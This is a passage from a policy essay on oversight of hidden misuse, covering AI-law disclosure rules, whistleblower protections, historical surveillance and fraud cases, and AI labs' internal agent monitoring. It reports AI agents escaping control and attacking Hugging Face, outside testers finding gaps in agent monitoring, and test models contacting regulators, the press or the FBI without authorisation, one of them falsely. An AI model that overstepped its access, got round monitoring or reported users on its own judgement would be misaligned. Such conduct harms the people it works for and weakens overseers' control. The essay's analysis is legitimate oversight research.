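The European Union's AI Act may reach further, because it covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use". Stix and colleagues think this could include internal deployment, as do Kwon and Casper. The main difficulty is that the Act exempts systems developed and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Stix and colleagues dismissed this exemption because they found it in a recital, an explanatory note that cannot override the law's articles. But Kwon and Casper cite an article that contains the same exemption. They argue that it should not cover a model that speeds up the development of commercial products. That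 seems the more natural reading of "sole purpose", but it remains untested.

A code of practice sets out how companies can comply with the act's rules for general-purpose models. Companies that sign it must assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents, even if they never release the model. But they have to give regulators a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results only when they place it on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mainly receive a "high-level description" of the company's safety procedures. The company also largely decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new assessment.

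US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would let the Department of Energy demand a model's code, training data and weights. This would allow a much deeper inspection than the state laws do, but officials would first have to know that the model existed. The bill's main penalty is a ban on releasing models that do not comply, which would have little effect on a company that did not plan to release its model.

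President Trump has tried to take control of AI regulation from the states with an executive order he signed shortly before New York passed its law, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). SB 53 lets California accept compliance with an equally strict federal standard for reporting incidents.

### Access by invitation

Companies sometimes let outsiders test their internal monitoring without a law requiring it. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in March that one of its staff had spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents and had found weaknesses, some of which Anthropic had since fixed. In October, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reported that outside testers with deep access had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring too. That month, OpenAI said in *How we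 detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

These visits were worthwhile because a tester who gets past a monitoring system proves that it has a gap, which the company can then close. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the system has no gaps, because three weeks may not be long enough to find one. The results also go out of date as the company changes its models and software. Unless the company invites the testers back, the public has to take its word that the gaps were closed.

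The company also decides what outside investigators can examine. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI and two outside research firms published reports on the attack on 26 August, but OpenAI still had not disclosed everything. METR, which took part, wrote that OpenAI had planned for two days on its premises and then invited the investigators back twice to see more data. They could not run the unreleased model mainly responsible for the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This kept them from testing what else the model might have done, although it was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company.

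Monitoring of this kind is meant to catch AI agents that disobey the company. If an agent quietly manipulates a market because an executive told it to, the monitoring software may not flag it, and the staff who read the alerts work for the same executive. To detect this kind of misuse, outsiders would need to see what people had asked the models to do, and companies have more reason to refuse that access. Outsiders who rely on invitations also learn nothing about companies that don't invite them.

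### The case against wider disclosure

Companies have real reasons to keep their internal models secret. Details of how they train and test a model may be worth billions to a competitor, and a regulator who received them might leak them or have to release them under public records law. Unreleased models are also targets for foreign spies, who could use a detailed account of a model's abilities to decide which company to steal from. Stix and colleagues share some of this concern and think the public should learn little about particular models, partly because such news could push rival companies to race each other.

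Kwon and Casper reply that other industries have solved similar problems. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies give regulators their trial plans and results before a drug goes on sale. Confidentiality rules protect the companies' secrets in both cases. These examples largely answer the objection about trade secrets, since an inspector can check a company's claims without publishing its methods. They do less to answer the fear of spies, who could steal a secret from any office that holds it. A small state agency may be easier to break into than the company itself.

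Reporting also takes time. The line between an experiment and ordinary use is hard to draw, so a broad rule could burden harmless research. Engineers trying to stop an attack should not have to spend their time writing to regulators. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first and a full report once the danger has passed. For less urgent matters, companies could report at regular intervals and combine their findings so that nobody is punished for discovering a problem.

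They also point out that a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that stays silent. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the Hugging Face attack it asked California to make the law stricter. OpenAI may have changed its mind about the risks, but it would also benefit from a rule that made its competitors disclose as much as it had.

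## Whistleblowing, from OpenAI's exit agreements to the new laws

When nobody outside a company can see how it uses a model, its own staff are most likely to expose misuse. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms on 17 May, reporting that even admitting the agreement existed would break it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

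That could be a lot of money because, according to Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024), equity often makes up most of what technology companies pay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Most people would at least hesitate to do the same. The agreement was also secret, so a journalist who heard no criticism of OpenAI from former staff could not have known that they had promised not to criticize the company.

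Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. If so, the threat alone had been enough to keep people quiet. Altman also said he had not known about the provision, and called it "one of the few times i've been genuinely embarrassed running openai", in a post quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Vox then published documents showing that the company had given some departing employees only seven days to sign. On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

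### Warnings and reports

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism and to set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted protection for staff who go public after other routes have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them did not involve breaking the law.

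The best-known warning came two years later, on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity there vested. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to race would lead it to do.

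David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned a few weeks later. In an essay in *The Atlantic*, he said that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" (quoted in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and fixing problems afterwards "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

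Coxon and Robinson were warning about a general danger rather than reporting a hidden act. An engineer might tell a regulator, for example, that on 3 March an executive had an unreleased model read customers' private messages to find out who was talking to journalists. The regulator could then demand that day's logs, question the executive and tell the customers. Nothing in Coxon's posts or in the published accounts of Robinson's essay would let anyone take such steps. Their warnings may still do more good than any single report if they lead to better laws, but they are weak evidence that insiders would expose a particular abuse.

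An engineer with such a report also takes a bigger risk, because she has to reveal something confidential. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details from what he shared. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

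The public accounts don't show who is right. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, notes a report that some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's computer infrastructure, which a company has good reason to protect. She also quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, who says that California law protects disclosures to the government or within the company but not to private groups or the press. He thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to those groups or the press. The researchers said they feared the firings had already made colleagues less willing to speak, which could happen even if OpenAI's decision was fair.

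### Whether to leave

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged the employees who care most about safety to leave the leading AI companies. Bengio (2026) argues that safety work at these companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He is also recruiting these employees for groups such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI.

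He concedes that people inside have "vastly more information and resources than the public does". That matters a lot for hidden misuse, because someone who resigns can describe what she saw up to her last day but not what the company does next, and her replacement may be less inclined to object. If the most worried people all leave at once, the company loses the staff most likely to report misuse.

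There are some answers to this. A person who stays for years without reporting anything is no use as a witness, and Coxon told *Time* that many colleagues had accepted the race and kept working. People can also report problems before they leave, or check the companies from outside. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR because "the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies" (*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, 2026). But METR sees only what the companies agree to show it. Employees can also speak up without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon and kept his job, as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

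Following Bengio's advice might slow the race, but it would probably make secret abuses inside the companies harder to discover.

### Who the laws protect

California's SB 53 and the European rules deal specifically with AI staff, and both are in force. An American federal bill would do the same but has not become law.

| | Who has protection | For reporting what | To whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
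| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power to act |
| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act (since August 2026) | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and people who help them | A breach of the AI Act | The company or a regulator, and in some cases the public |
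| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and independent contractors, including former employees | A breach of federal law involving AI, a security weakness, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | The company, regulators, law enforcement or Congress |

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates and brief its directors every quarter, leaving out any director the report accuses. Excluding the accused is sensible when an executive misuses a model, although the executive's subordinates may still run the channel.

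SB 53 protects warnings about danger only above a very high threshold, as Sayidali and colleagues point out, because it defines catastrophic risk narrowly. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or other breach of law to the authorities or to a manager. So an engineer who reported illegal wiretapping would be protected, but one who reported a secret and perhaps legal use of customers' messages might not be.

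The European directive covers more people. It also protects someone who goes to the press if a regulator has failed to act within three months (six in complicated cases), or if there is an imminent danger to the public. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports about AI. But a report must concern a breach of the AI Act, which exempts some research models and all systems used only for military or national security purposes.

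The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced on 15 May, goes further by covering a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. LawAI considers this the bill's most important feature. Under the bill, an employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face attack could have reported it without first working out which law it would break.

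The bill would also make retaliation easier to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the two were unconnected and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and in an ordinary lawsuit she would have to prove the company's motive. Modern Action, a site that summarises bills, says complaints under the bill would follow an existing Labor Department process. There, an employee has to show only that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway.

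The Senate referred the bill to a committee on the day it was introduced, and BillTrack50, which tracks legislation, lists no action since. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In August, Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment was the proposal's best chance of a vote.

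Even if the AI Whistleblower Protection Act passes, some gaps will remain. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* recommends that it cover companies that break their own safety rules. That would matter for internal models, since SB 53 leaves companies to write most of those rules. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that the bill protects former employees and contractors but "stops there", so a friend who helped one of them would have no protection.

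A more serious gap is that some hidden misuse endangers nobody's safety. If a company secretly profiles millions of people using data it bought legally, the person who reports it may not be able to point to a broken law or a danger to public health. Snowden had much the same problem, because he objected to surveillance that the rules allowed.

Staff on classified projects face further limits. An OpenAI engineer with a security clearance who saw the Pentagon misuse a model could report it to the department's inspector general or to Congress, and a law on defence contractors would forbid her employer to punish her. That law excludes the intelligence agencies. A separate law has protected their contractors' staff since 2018, but those workers can't take a retaliation claim to court. The engineer can't tell the public in either case, so a report about something officials already know about and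 consider legal is likely to lead to no action.

### What insiders expose, and what it costs them

The best evidence about who uncovers hidden wrongdoing comes from corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Excluding cases that companies revealed themselves, employees exposed 17%, the media 13%, industry-specific regulators 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC, the main market regulator, 7%. Employees exposed more than twice as many cases as the SEC, but only about a sixth of the total.

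These shares cover only discovered frauds. The same economists later estimated that about two thirds of corporate fraud goes undetected. Unlike covert surveillance, fraud eventually loses investors money, and short sellers can profit from finding it early. Fewer outsiders can notice hidden uses of AI, so employees probably matter more for exposing them, though the study can't show how much more.

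Christopher Wylie's case is closer to hidden AI misuse. In 2018 Wylie, who had worked for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, revealed that it had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles to target voters with advertisements matched to their personalities. The users had no way of noticing. Federal inquiries followed his disclosure. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal describes him as one of the few technology whistleblowers to risk a lawsuit by breaking a nondisclosure agreement. Katyal argues that protecting such people is a way around trade secrecy, which otherwise keeps the workings of algorithms from the people they affect.

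Many whistleblowers are punished for reporting. In the fraud study, 82% of the employees whose names became public said they had been fired, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities. A survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American non-profit, found that 79% of US employees who reported misconduct in 2020 said they suffered retaliation. Both figures rely on employees' own accounts, which some employers would dispute. But what happened to others will influence people deciding whether to report, as it did after the prosecution of Thomas Drake, an NSA official.

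One remedy is to pay whistleblowers. Since 2010 the SEC has offered them between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects in a case, if these exceed $1 million. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, including $279 million to one person. In that financial year it received almost 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and paid 47 whistleblowers. So a reward programme needs a large staff to sort through the tips.

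Reasonable evidence suggests that rewards work. In the fraud study, employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care but only 14% in other industries. The government is a major customer in health care, and whistleblowers can claim a share of what it recovers, though the industry may differ in other ways. Berger and Lee (2022) compared companies that the SEC's programme affected to different degrees and estimated that it reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22%. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied a similar reward law in parts of the United States where courts had made it more generous. Whistleblowers filed more lawsuits there, and a larger share ended in a settlement, which suggests that the extra cases were not frivolous.

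Rewards would be harder to offer to staff at AI companies, because a reward is a share of a penalty and SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. A 30 per cent reward would therefore be at most $300,000 per violation, less than a sixth of the equity that Kokotajlo put at risk. The federal bill offers protection but no reward. Staff at publicly traded AI companies may already be able to use the SEC's programme and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which forbids retaliation. But Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that Sarbanes-Oxley covers only matters such as securities fraud. Secretly watching customers is not securities fraud unless the company also misled its investors about it.

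### When fewer people know

AI could weaken whistleblowing by doing the work of people who would otherwise have known about a secret. As with random audits, if each of *n* insiders has an independent chance *p* of exposing a project in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, the chance of exposure within a year is 63% with 100 insiders. With five, it is about 5% within a year and about 40% over ten years.

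Real insiders are not independent, since they share an employer and often a set of beliefs, and a wrongdoer will choose the five most loyal. That makes a small group even less likely to leak, and Project Shamrock's small circle kept its secret for 30 years. It also matters which workers AI replaces, because much of the risk to a secret comes from people who maintain systems or handle paperwork, and AI agents can now do a lot of that work. Snowden was a contractor, and whoever leaked Microsoft's documents about Unit 8200 did not have to be running the surveillance.

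AI agents could also make some misconduct easier to detect. An executive who gives instructions to agents creates a written record, whereas one who gives them to a colleague over lunch does not. In the Libor inquiry, traders' messages were the main evidence of manipulation. An inspector with the agents' logs might learn more than any whistleblower could tell her. But the company owns the logs and can delete them, and somebody has to suspect a problem before anyone reads them. I also expect the remaining employees to see more, because an engineer supervising 50 agents has a wider view than one who writes a small part of a program.

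### Models that report their users

AI models that take over work people used to do might also take over some of the whistleblowing. In May 2025 Anthropic published tests in which Claude Opus 4 worked inside a simulated drug company, with access to email and instructions to act boldly on its values. It found evidence that the company had falsified clinical trial data, and it emailed regulators and a news organisation without asking anyone. The developer Theo Browne then built a public test, SnitchBench, with a similar scenario, and models from several companies contacted the authorities.

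How often a model blows the whistle depends heavily on the set-up. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) found large differences between model families. Telling a model to act morally made it report more often, while giving it a more complicated task or more obvious alternatives to reporting made it report less. Nobody could rely on this behaviour to expose a real crime, since a wrongdoer can choose the model and write its instructions.

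Models also raise false alarms. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 test in which models ran a simulated vending machine business, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly decided that it had closed the business. When the simulation kept charging its $2 daily fee, the model tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI. That model is now old, but even a very low error rate would produce many false reports if a model were widely used. Suppose companies give a model ten million tasks a day and one in a million involves serious fraud. If the model wrongly reports one innocent task in 100,000, it will make about 100 false accusations a day and at most ten true ones. Someone could also plant forged documents to make a model accuse a rival.

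Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly decided against letting their models blow the whistle. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could be right in principle, once other options have run out. But it also says that Claude's judgement is not yet good enough and that society has no system for handling such reports, so Claude should "basically rule out unauthorized whistleblowing as an option". OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, tells its models not to enforce law or morality, and gives whistleblowing as an example of such enforcement.

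That seems right for reports to the police or the press. A human whistleblower can check her suspicions with a colleague and usually knows the company well, while a model may see only the files someone chose to show it. A more cautious arrangement would let a model send its concerns to someone the customer had named in advance, such as an internal auditor. This could catch a dishonest employee, but it would do little about a dishonest chief executive unless the law required the recipient to be outside the company.

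A model can also refuse to help. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that people seizing power illegitimately have always needed, and to refuse as a soldier or an official might. A mistaken refusal does less damage than a false report, but refusing leaves a real wrongdoer free to try another model. Refusal also offers no protection when staff at an AI company use a helpful-only version, which will not refuse.

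## What the cases have in common, and whether hidden harm needs different oversight

The table compares ten of the cases. The durations are approximate, and most run until the public learned of the misuse.

| Case | Years hidden | Who exposed it | Records that existed | Who missed it, and why | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project Shamrock | 30 | Senate investigators, helped by a CIA list and a press leak | A few files at the NSA and the National Archives | Senate committees, which had almost no staff cleared to ask | New intelligence committees and the FISA Court |
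| COINTELPRO | 15 | Burglars, then reporters | Detailed FBI files | Attorneys general and a House subcommittee, which knew part and did not ask for more | The FBI closed the programmes |
| NSA phone records | 12 | Edward Snowden, a contractor | Secret court orders and sworn reports | The FISA Court and congressional committees, which knew and allowed it | Bulk collection ended in 2015 |
| FBI participants filter | 10 | Justice Department reviewers on a visit | None of its use | Auditors, who worked from the search log | The FBI rebuilt it with a log |
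| MI5's unlawful data storage | 4 | MI5, after years of staff concerns | Incomplete records of copying and deletion | Inspectors, who visited but did not find it | A tribunal ruled against MI5 but let it keep the data |
| Crypto AG | 50 | Journalists with leaked CIA and German histories | Those histories and old Swiss files | Swiss police, whom Swiss intelligence misled | A Swiss inquiry called for ministers to know of such operations |
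| Unit 8200's archive on Microsoft's cloud | 3 | Journalists with leaked documents | Microsoft's business records | Microsoft, which had promised not to read customers' data | Microsoft cut off some services |
| Libor | 3 to the first public doubts, 7 to the first fine | Journalists, then regulators | Public estimates and private messages | Barclays' compliance staff, who did not deal with warnings | Regulation, then the end of Libor |
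| Volkswagen | 7 | Outside researchers | Laboratory results that looked clean | Regulators, who tested cars indoors | Road tests |
| OpenAI's escaped agents | Under 1 | Hugging Face, the victim, then OpenAI | Both companies' computer records | California officials, because the attack fell below the reporting threshold | OpenAI asked for a stricter law |

### How the misuse came to light

A victim exposed only one of the ten cases. Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents because it was monitoring its own servers. Few people who own a phone or rent a flat could do that kind of monitoring. Routine inspection also exposed just one case, the FBI's participants filter. Leaked or stolen internal documents exposed four others: COINTELPRO, the phone records programme, Crypto AG and the archive on Microsoft's cloud.

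With Volkswagen and Libor, outsiders found the first evidence without inside help. Researchers could drive a car and measure its exhaust, and journalists could compare the banks' published estimates with other market prices. But neither group could show that anyone had cheated. The proof came from a confession by Volkswagen's engineers and, in the Libor case, from the traders' messages.

The five secrets that lasted longest all belonged to governments, perhaps partly because a government can imprison people for revealing its secrets, while a company can usually only fire or sue them. But MI5's data problem lasted just four years, and ten cases are too few to prove much.

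In most of the cases, someone inside had written down what was going on. Those records rarely started an investigation, because the people who held them did not want to search them, but they were often decisive once an outsider had a reason to ask. The SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail suggests that regulators can also use records to form the first suspicion if they can search them directly.

Reforms usually fixed one fault but left a similar one possible. The FBI added a log to its filter, but according to press reports the bureau was also using a second tool of the same kind. After Congress ended bulk collection, phone companies sent the NSA records it had no right to receive. Unit 8200 reportedly moved its recordings elsewhere. Europe's road tests seem to have worked better, probably because they measure the pollution itself, regardless of how the software was rigged.

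### Overseers who knew

Some overseers lacked the information they needed. The Senate's cleared staff had heard of no wrongdoing at the NSA, the FBI's auditors had a log that left out the filter, and American regulators had accurate measurements of how Volkswagen's cars behaved indoors. More access or a different test would have given them a good chance of finding the problem.

Other overseers had the information and did little with it. Officials who read about the FBI's "disruptive techniques" asked for no details. Barclays' compliance department received three warnings about Libor. NIST took six years to advise against Dual_EC after two cryptographers showed that it could contain a back door. More access would have changed little in these cases. The overseers needed a duty to respond, a deadline, or somebody above them who could see that they had done nothing.

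The phone records programme shows both failures. The FISA Court did not know that the NSA's alert list broke the court's rules, and it acted when it found out. But the court and the intelligence committees knew that the NSA was collecting phone records in bulk. Most of their members thought this was lawful, and those who objected could not explain why in public. A good inspector could have discovered the alert list violations, but only public debate was likely to end the bulk collection, and the public first had to know about it.

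Overseers may also ask the right question and get a false answer. MI5 talked inspectors out of a correct finding about Agent X, and Swiss intelligence told the police that it had no sign of foreign agencies behind Crypto.

### The cases nobody has found

A comparison of hidden misuse can include only the cases that somebody discovered, so the typical case may last much longer than the table suggests. The comparison also omits misuse that oversight prevented, such as an improper search that an inspector's visits deterred. Leaks may therefore look more important, and inspections less useful, than they are.

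*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates the share of corporate fraud that goes undetected. In late 2001 an accounting scandal broke at the energy company Enron, and it led to the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. About a fifth of large American public companies had been using Andersen and had to find new auditors. Journalists and short sellers now had a strong reason to look for fraud at these companies in particular.

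The economists counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Let *f* be the share of companies committing fraud and *p* the normal chance of detection. Among companies with other auditors, the share caught is *f* × *p*. Now assume that Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. The share caught among them is then simply *f*, and dividing the first share by the second gives the chance of detection:

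(*f* × *p*) / *f* = *p*

If investigators catch 2% of ordinary companies and 6% of Andersen's former clients, for example, the normal chance of detection is one in three.

The sample had 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies. The estimates of *p* ranged from 29% for frauds that auditors detected to 52% for cases in which the SEC took enforcement action. The method works best for the kinds of misconduct that a new auditor would notice, and for those the combined estimate was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. That estimate implies that about two thirds of corporate fraud goes undetected and that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

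Either assumption could be wrong. Dyck and colleagues checked whether Andersen's clients were unusually dishonest by comparing them with other companies on eight measures for 1998 to 2000, and found no sign that they were. They repeated the test for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded, and found no significant difference between the groups.

The estimate of undetected fraud is almost certainly too low, because it assumes that every fraud came out. If scrutiny exposed only 80% of the frauds in the example, the true rate of fraud would be 7.5% and the normal chance of detection about 27%. "Fraud" here means alleged fraud, since the companies settled these cases before any court ruled on intent.

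The one-third detection rate for fraud at large public companies does not apply to spy agencies or to AI companies' internal models. Large public companies must publish audited accounts, their investors lose money when a fraud collapses, and lawyers compete to sue them. Nothing similar happens after a secret wiretap, so the chance of detection is probably lower, but nobody has measured it.

The method might carry over, but it requires a sudden increase in scrutiny of some organisations and not of similar ones. The Church Committee's extensive scrutiny uncovered a good deal of misconduct within about a year, but there was no similar agency to compare with the NSA.

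An AI regulator could create the comparison on purpose. It might pick a tenth of a company's internal projects at random, examine them intensively, and leave the rest to ordinary reporting. If the intensive checks found breaches in 4% of their projects and ordinary reporting found them in 1% of the rest, ordinary reporting would be catching at most about a quarter of the projects with breaches.

### What different oversight could do

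The argument for treating hidden harm differently starts from the failure of fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints from those affected. In nine of the ten cases, the victims did not expose the misuse. Somebody else therefore has to look for it without waiting for a complaint, and they need evidence to examine.

Inspections of this kind have a mixed record. Inspectors found the FBI's filter but missed Volkswagen's cheating and the data MI5 held unlawfully. Inspectors probably do best when they arrive unannounced and examine the system as well as its records.

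A compulsory audit trail would help most in cases like the filter, where nobody can now reconstruct what happened. But a legal duty to keep a log is not enough. Congress had required the FBI to record its search terms since 2018, and use of the filter still went unrecorded. An outside tester could run a few searches by every available route and check that each one appears in the log.

Telling people afterwards would turn some hidden harms into overt ones. Notice could have reached many of COINTELPRO's targets while they were still able to complain. But American prosecutors went five years without notifying any defendant about Section 702 surveillance, and Britain, which requires notice only for serious harm, issues hardly any. A duty to notify would need a deadline, and a judge rather than the agency should approve any delay. Notice does little for a driver who overpaid by a few pence, since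 she would have no reason to act on it.

Wider standing would have let the plaintiffs in *Clapper* argue about whether the surveillance was lawful instead of whether it had affected them. The European Court of Human Rights has heard cases from people who cannot prove they were watched since 1978, so wider standing is workable. It helps mainly when people know about a law but not whom the government targets under it. Nobody could have sued over Shamrock, because people have to suspect surveillance before they can challenge it in court.

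Inspectors with security clearances can see what judges and journalists usually can't. The Agent X case suggests they should check an agency's statements against the original files, particularly when the agency disputes a finding. They also need permission to tell the public some of what they find, which Senator Wyden lacked.

Higher penalties could make up for a low chance of detection when the offender is a company. If the authorities catch one fraud in three, a fine has to be three times the gain to cancel it out, or between 2.2 and 4.2 times across the confidence interval. But fining a government agency mostly moves public money around, and very large fines give everyone more reason to keep quiet. Leniency for those who come forward is therefore worth keeping, as when Barclays escaped a European Union fine by revealing a cartel that rigged Euribor, a similar benchmark for the euro. Personal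 penalties for deleting or falsifying records may be more useful than higher fines, because prosecutors can often prove what someone did to a file more easily than what a trader intended.

### The case against a separate system

Harm is usually partly hidden and partly visible. Tenants knew their rent but not how RealPage's software had influenced it, and many Palestinians assumed that Israel listened to some of their calls. If a law applied only to hidden harm, cases would begin with a dispute over whether the harm was hidden, and the wrongdoer would hold most of the evidence. Legislators can avoid this by imposing duties on anyone who carries out certain activities, such as searching intercepted messages or running a powerful unreleased model, whether or not anyone has noticed a harm.

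Existing law might also be enough if officials enforced it. Volkswagen's software, the NSA's alert list and the FBI's filter all broke rules already in force. *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), a study by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), takes a similar view of more diffuse harm. It argues that EU law focuses on identifiable injuries and misses effects that build up from many lawful choices, such as how platforms rank what people see. But it recommends applying existing acts consistently, improving access to data and strengthening enforcement, rather than passing new legislation.

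That is a good argument against writing many new prohibitions. But in these cases enforcement often failed because nobody with the power to act knew about the breach. Officials needed new ways to find breaches, and telling them to enforce the law harder would not have helped. Bulk collection of phone records and pricing programs that learn to collude are different, because lawyers disagree about what the law forbids even when they know the facts.

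New inspectors may also grow too close to the organisations they inspect. Congress limited senators to eight years on the intelligence committee for this reason. Weak inspection can also do harm by giving false reassurance. British inspections missed MI5's breach, yet they reassured the European Court of Human Rights. A second body that occasionally tests the inspectors would reduce this risk, at some cost.

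Better technology might make a new system of oversight unnecessary. Tshilidzi Marwala argues in United Nations University's *AI Makes It Hard to Hide and Harder to Stay Safe* that AI makes checking cheaper, faster and more continuous, so people who profit from what others can't see will find it harder to hide. In the Libor inquiry, the FSA's auditors could closely read only a small fraction of the records they searched. A language model could read them all, which would make police-patrol oversight far more affordable.

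But AI makes checking easier only for those who have the data. A bank can use AI to watch its traders, and a spy agency can use it to watch its analysts, but the people whose messages the agency reads can't use it to check on the agency. No model could have found the filter's searches in a log that left them out. Marwala also expects accountability to weaken, because a developer, a supplier and a manager can each blame the others when an automated decision does damage.

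The broadest objection is that monitoring can itself become surveillance, and that each new system for catching hidden misuse gives someone a power they could misuse in secret. The SEC's audit trail covers millions of innocent investors, and OpenAI finds spies among its users by examining what people tell ChatGPT.

### Lessons from environmental law

Smuha's *Beyond the individual* offers a detailed plan for dealing with harms that individuals can't or won't challenge. People may not know about a harm, may have too little at stake to act, or may have consented to the practice that causes it. For example, someone may give a company personal data in return for a free service, and the company may then use that data to manipulate other people. Pollution raises similar difficulties, and European environmental law does not rely solely on individuals to sue over it.

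Smuha would borrow three of its methods. Organisations would have to assess how certain AI systems might affect society before using them, publish the assessment and, especially in the public sector, invite comments. A public agency would gather independent information about AI's effects, as the European Environment Agency does for air and water. Anyone could ask what AI systems public authorities use, comment on planned ones, and go to court if an authority skipped the assessment or broke the rules, without having to prove that they were personally harmed.

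The first draft of the EU's AI Act, from 2021, contained only part of this. Smuha welcomed its public enforcement but noted that risk assessments would stay private and that citizens would have no right to complain to the regulator.

These methods suit harms that leave a trace in public. An environmental agency can sample a river without the polluter's permission, and researchers caught Volkswagen in much the same way. A public agency could collect rents or petrol prices and look for signs of coordination, but it could not sample a secret archive. Smuha accepts exceptions for national security, which would probably exclude at least six of the ten cases in the table. She also concedes that damage to something like the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill.

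### Monitoring AI chips

Some researchers want to build monitoring into the specialised chips that train and run large AI models. A few companies make nearly all of these chips, and nobody can copy one over the internet, so they are easier to track than software.

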